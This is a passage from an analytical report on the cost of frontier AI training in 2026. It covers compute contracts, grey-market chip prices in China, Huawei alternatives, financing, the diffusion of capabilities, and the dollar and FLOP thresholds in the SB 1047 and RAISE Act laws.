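- Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the five largest deals will average $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, more than a quarter above October's revenue rate.

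Anthropic can afford frontier training for a year or two under almost any assumption, and after that only if its revenue keeps growing. It can leave its deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027, but it must make its minimum payments to Google and Amazon whether or not it uses the chips. OpenAI's revenue is broadly similar, at $50 billion a year according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, which cites a source who spoke to Reuters.

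### Start-ups and public programmes

A company without a long contract pays the market rate. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026) gives a US rate of $7.19 an hour for a B300 in late November, down from $7.72 in October. At that rate, the 10^26 run costs $200 million. The Chinese start-ups MiniMax and Z.ai spent $141 million and $216 million on all their research computing in a year. The run would have cost more than MiniMax's total and nearly all of Z.ai's, leaving little or nothing for experiments. A run a tenth the size costs $20 million, or about $44 million including experiments at the factor of 2.2, which either company could have afforded.

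A longer contract lowers the hourly rate but requires credit. To finish in 100 days, the start-up needs 11,600 GB300s. Suppose a provider offers them at $4.11 per chip-hour, the break-even rate with a 15% return, but requires a three-year contract with 30–40% paid in advance. The contract is worth $1.25 billion, and the advance is $380–500 million, about twice the cost of renting for 100 days at the market rate. The lower rate is worthwhile only if the company can use or sublet the chips for the other 995 days.

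A $10 million university grant pays for 3.4 million H100-hours at November's price of $2.95 per hour. That is enough for about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of the compute in the example run, but still more than the $2.75 million Olmo 3 project used.

A national programme could buy the 11,600 GB300s outright, at a cost of about $1.3 billion for the hardware and buildings at small-order prices. Governments spend that much on scientific equipment, but they usually share it among many users. If one project gets a tenth of the chips, the 100-day run takes almost three years, and by then the model is well behind the frontier. Whether a programme can afford frontier-scale training therefore depends on whether it is willing to give most of the machine to one team.

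### Chinese developers

The US bans exports of the B300 to China, and prices there have climbed all year as enforcement has tightened. The prices for late 2025 and April 2026 come from a Reuters report in The Standard, *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* repeats a Financial Times figure that Freedom Bunker dates to June. According to Freedom Bunker, the latest price comes from three resellers who spoke to the South China Morning Post.

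| Date | Eight-GPU B300 server in China | Similar server in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan | $500,000 |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $550,000 |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | About $400,000 |
| Late November 2026 | 22 million yuan ($3 million) | $550,000, or $770,000–1.2 million in listings |

The premium depends on which US price is used. Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* puts it at five to six times, while Freedom Bunker estimates 2.5 to 4 times from third-party listings. The higher estimate is probably closer, because a US price of $550,000 a server works out to about $69,000 per GPU, the same as in the 2026 purchase orders for GB300 racks, and listings tend to be higher than what buyers pay.

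It is less clear how many buyers pay $3 million. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* reports warnings that many sellers may be middlemen or scammers. Rents also look too low for that price. In April, a B300 server in China rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month. At that rent, an owner who had paid 22 million yuan would need almost ten years to recover the money. Rents have risen since, by nearly 10% in the second half of November alone, but they would need to be several times April's level to justify the purchase. The most likely explanation is that $3 million is the price of the last few machines, and that most of China's Nvidia chips arrived when they were much cheaper.

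A Chinese developer would therefore do better to rent older chips. The run would cost about $230 million at October's offer of 132,000 yuan a month for an eight-GPU H200 server, not far above what an American start-up pays. But a 100-day run needs some 3,700 of these servers at once, and nothing suggests that the market could supply them. Renting abroad has also become harder, because since 19 November data centres have needed US government approval before giving Chinese AI companies access to large groups of advanced chips. Freedom Bunker reports that operators in Southeast Asia have since put B300s up for sale. The rule raises prices in Shenzhen but may therefore be lowering them slightly for other buyers.

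Prices for chips from Huawei, the main domestic alternative, are harder to find, but they can be estimated by comparison with the B30A, a proposed half-size B300 at half the price. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours export controls, finds that the B30A would offer 2.9 times the performance per dollar of Huawei's Ascend 910C. With Epoch AI's price range for the GB300, that implies about $22,000–28,000 for a 910C.

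The 2.9 ratio overstates Nvidia's advantage for training. The Institute for Progress describes the B30A as almost twice as powerful as the H100, which is true only at the B300's unusually high 4-bit speed. At 16 or 8 bits, the advantage falls to about 1.9. The table's $180 million applies that ratio to the whole system and allows for 2.5 times the power, a figure also from the Institute for Progress. It assumes that Huawei's chips reach 40% utilisation, which is generous because their software is prone to faults. At 30%, the cost is about $235 million.

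On these numbers, Huawei's chips became cheaper per operation than smuggled B300s in spring or early summer, when the price of a B300 server passed roughly 7–8 million yuan. Some developers still pay more for Nvidia because their code depends on its software and because Huawei can't make enough chips. Forecasts from October 2025 put Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s. A 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP would use 5–12% of that output. A 10^27 FLOP run of the same length would use from half to more than all of it, so at that scale the number of chips limits a Chinese developer, regardless of its budget.

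### When Nvidia raises its prices

If Nvidia charged 15% more for its racks, the large cloud company's cost for the 10^26 run would rise from $86 million to $95 million. Google's would stay at $53 million, so its cost advantage would grow from $33 million to $42 million without any improvement in its chips.

That assumes Nvidia's margin is the cause. If memory becomes more expensive, Google also pays more, by an amount that depends on Broadcom's margin. Nvidia's plans for 2027 imply that it will raise prices by about $2.30 for each extra dollar of cost. Broadcom will raise its price by $2.50 if it keeps a 60% margin on the TPU. Amazon's design partners reportedly earn much less on Trainium, so Amazon would probably pay little more than the extra dollar. A memory shortage is therefore more likely to widen Amazon's advantage over Nvidia's customers than to widen Google's.

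When Google sells or rents out its TPUs, it passes on part of the saving to customers. If Google took its own 60% gross margin on the chips, a customer's cost for the run would be about $70 million, roughly halfway between Google's $53 million and the $86 million on Nvidia racks. In a shortage, Google could charge nearly as much as the equivalent Nvidia hardware costs and keep almost all of the saving.

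So far, the customers who benefit are very large. Anthropic has committed at least $114.5 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, and will pay Broadcom about $161 billion to rent TPUs. 22V Research expects custom chips from Broadcom to make up more than 70% of Anthropic's fleet by the end of the decade, and Nvidia's share to peak in 2027. A start-up that needs chips for three months has no comparable bargaining power. TPU sales therefore narrow the gap between Google and Anthropic much more than the gap between either of them and everyone else.

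### Who owns the chips and who lends the money

By the end of 2025 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. A 100-day training run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 293,000 H100s, or 2% of that total. The world has enough chips for a frontier run, but a few companies control most of them.

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Microsoft bought about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre products by value, Meta 13%, Amazon and Google 9% each, and Oracle 7–8%. Epoch inferred these shares from analysts' estimates, company accounts and Nvidia's statements, and the split between Amazon and Google is especially uncertain. The five companies also pay less than the average customer, so their share of the chips is a little higher than their share of the spending. Google and Amazon also have their own chips, TPUs and Trainium respectively.

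A laboratory that rents from these companies depends on its competitors. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic warns investors about this risk in its prospectus, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own needs first. After the listing, Amazon and Google together own 28.4% of Anthropic, which gives them a reason to keep it supplied. Anthropic has begun leasing its own data-centre capacity to reduce this dependence.

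Debt lets a laboratory use more chips than it could buy with its own cash. In one deal, a separate company borrowed money to buy TPUs, which it leases to Anthropic. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a capefearadvisors newsletter that reconstructs the deal from four other companies' filings, puts the debt at about $35 billion, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. That is nearly three times what Google spent on TPU chips in 2025. Forlini lists further potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon, though some of this may overlap with the $35 billion.

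With the guarantee, lenders rely more on Broadcom's credit than on Anthropic's. If it lowered the interest rate from 10% to 6%, the annual payment on $35 billion over five years would fall from $9.2 billion to $8.3 billion. A start-up without such a backer pays the higher rate or can't borrow at all. Lenders could also suddenly become unwilling to lend. Khaleej Times reports that chipmakers and cloud companies came under pressure in November over their valuations and the cost of AI infrastructure. A forecaster judging a laboratory's credit should ask what happens if suppliers stop guaranteeing its debt, because the same companies that sell it chips also invested in its private placement.

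### Concentration and diffusion

Some people expect rising costs to limit frontier training to a few firms. Others expect cheaper computing and better algorithms to make any given capability affordable to many. Both could be right, though the two groups often argue as if their predictions conflict.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two effects of getting more out of each dollar. Over time, a given level of performance costs less (the access effect), and a given budget buys better performance (the performance effect). *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had drawn the same distinction for training data. In the 2023 paper's model, the largest investor reaches a new capability first. A developer with a moderate budget reaches it later, when the largest investor already has more advanced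 ones.

The delay can be estimated. If a follower has a fixed budget and the cost of a given capability falls by a constant factor each year, then

delay in years = ln(leader's spending ÷ follower's budget) ÷ ln(annual fall in cost)

With price-performance growing 49% and algorithms becoming six times as efficient each year, the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of 8.9 a year. The follower below has $10 million, and the leader's spending matches the projection that starts at $100 million in 2026.

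| | Leader's 2026 model | Leader's 2027 model | Leader's 2029 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the leader | $100 million | $336 million | $3.8 billion |
| Follower's delay, efficiency gain of 6 | 1.1 years | 1.6 years | 2.7 years |
| Follower's delay, efficiency gain of 3 | 1.5 years | 2.3 years | 4.0 years |

Both predictions come true here, since the follower eventually matches every model the leader has trained but falls further behind each year. The delay would stay constant only if the follower's budget grew as fast as the leader's. The later columns are the least reliable because they assume the efficiency gain continues for several years.

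Chip prices matter less to the follower than algorithms do. The delay for the 2026 model would grow from 1.1 to 1.3 years if price-performance stopped improving but the sixfold algorithmic gain continued, and to almost six years if only algorithms stopped improving.

The evidence from 2026 fits the concentration view for the largest budgets, though Anthropic reached the frontier while owning few chips. It could do so because its revenue in the first nine months of the year was nearly 13 times that of a year earlier and suppliers competed for its business. A newcomer with the right product can still reach the frontier, but it then needs tens of billions of dollars a year to stay there.

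The diffusion view is more accurate for individual training runs. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, and a start-up could rent that much compute for $200 million or less. For most well-funded companies, the cost of the experiments behind such a run is a bigger barrier than the cost of the run itself.

The access effect matters more for judging the risk from a particular dangerous capability, because the capability spreads within a few years of its first appearance, however far ahead the leader is. The gap between budgets matters more for predicting who will win customers, or whether defenders will have better models than attackers.

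### Laws that set a limit in dollars

Legislators have used training cost to decide which models to regulate. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered a model if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Under the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, developers had to calculate that cost from average cloud prices at the start of training, so Google could not have used the lower cost of its own TPUs to stay below the threshold.

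Because a model had to pass both tests, the smallest covered run was the larger of

10^26 FLOP and $100 million ÷ market cost per FLOP

On GB300s, the dollar test and the FLOP test are equivalent at a rent of $3.60 an hour. At higher rents the dollar test has no effect, while at lower rents it exempts some models that pass the FLOP test. The B200 rows use Ornn's rental rates and treat the chip as 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

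| Start of training | Market cost of 10^26 FLOP | Smallest run covered by both tests | Smallest run covered by a FLOP test alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March 2026, B200 at $2.31 | $65 million | 1.5 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Six weeks later, B200 at $4.95 | $139 million | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2029, after falling 33% a year from $100 million in 2026 | $30 million | 3.3 × 10^26 | 10^26 |

A developer that began a run of 10^26 FLOP in March would have been exempt, while one that began the same run in April would have been covered as soon as it exceeded that figure. Over time, falling prices would exempt ever larger models. The legal blog Inside Global Tech notes that a state agency could have changed the FLOP threshold from 2027, but not the dollar amount, which would have risen only with inflation.

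New York's RAISE Act began with similar tests. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that, when the governor signed it in December 2025, the act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from them (trained on a larger model's output) for more than $5 million. The test for distilled models had no minimum number of operations, so the amount of compute needed to meet it would have changed with prices. At the B200's rental price in early March, $5 million bought 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Six weeks later it bought less than half as much, so the law would have covered much smaller models.

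New York dropped both dollar tests in an amendment signed in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The current text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It defines a frontier model only by whether its training used more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Chip prices, rental indices and the switch to 8-bit arithmetic therefore no longer affect which models qualify as frontier models.

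Better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less computation, so a fixed FLOP threshold gradually stops covering capabilities it once covered. If algorithms become six times as efficient in a year, a developer can match a model trained with 10^26 operations using only 1.7 × 10^25, well below a 10^26 threshold. Changes in computing prices don't affect a FLOP threshold, but a dollar threshold loses coverage faster whenever computing also gets cheaper.

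The amendment also changed which developers have the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework. The original law applied them to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. The current one applies them to frontier developers whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Anthropic and Google are far above that threshold. A start-up that raises $500 million from investors and spends $200 million renting B300s for a run just over 10^26 FLOP would have had these duties under the original law, but does not have them under the current one if it has little revenue.
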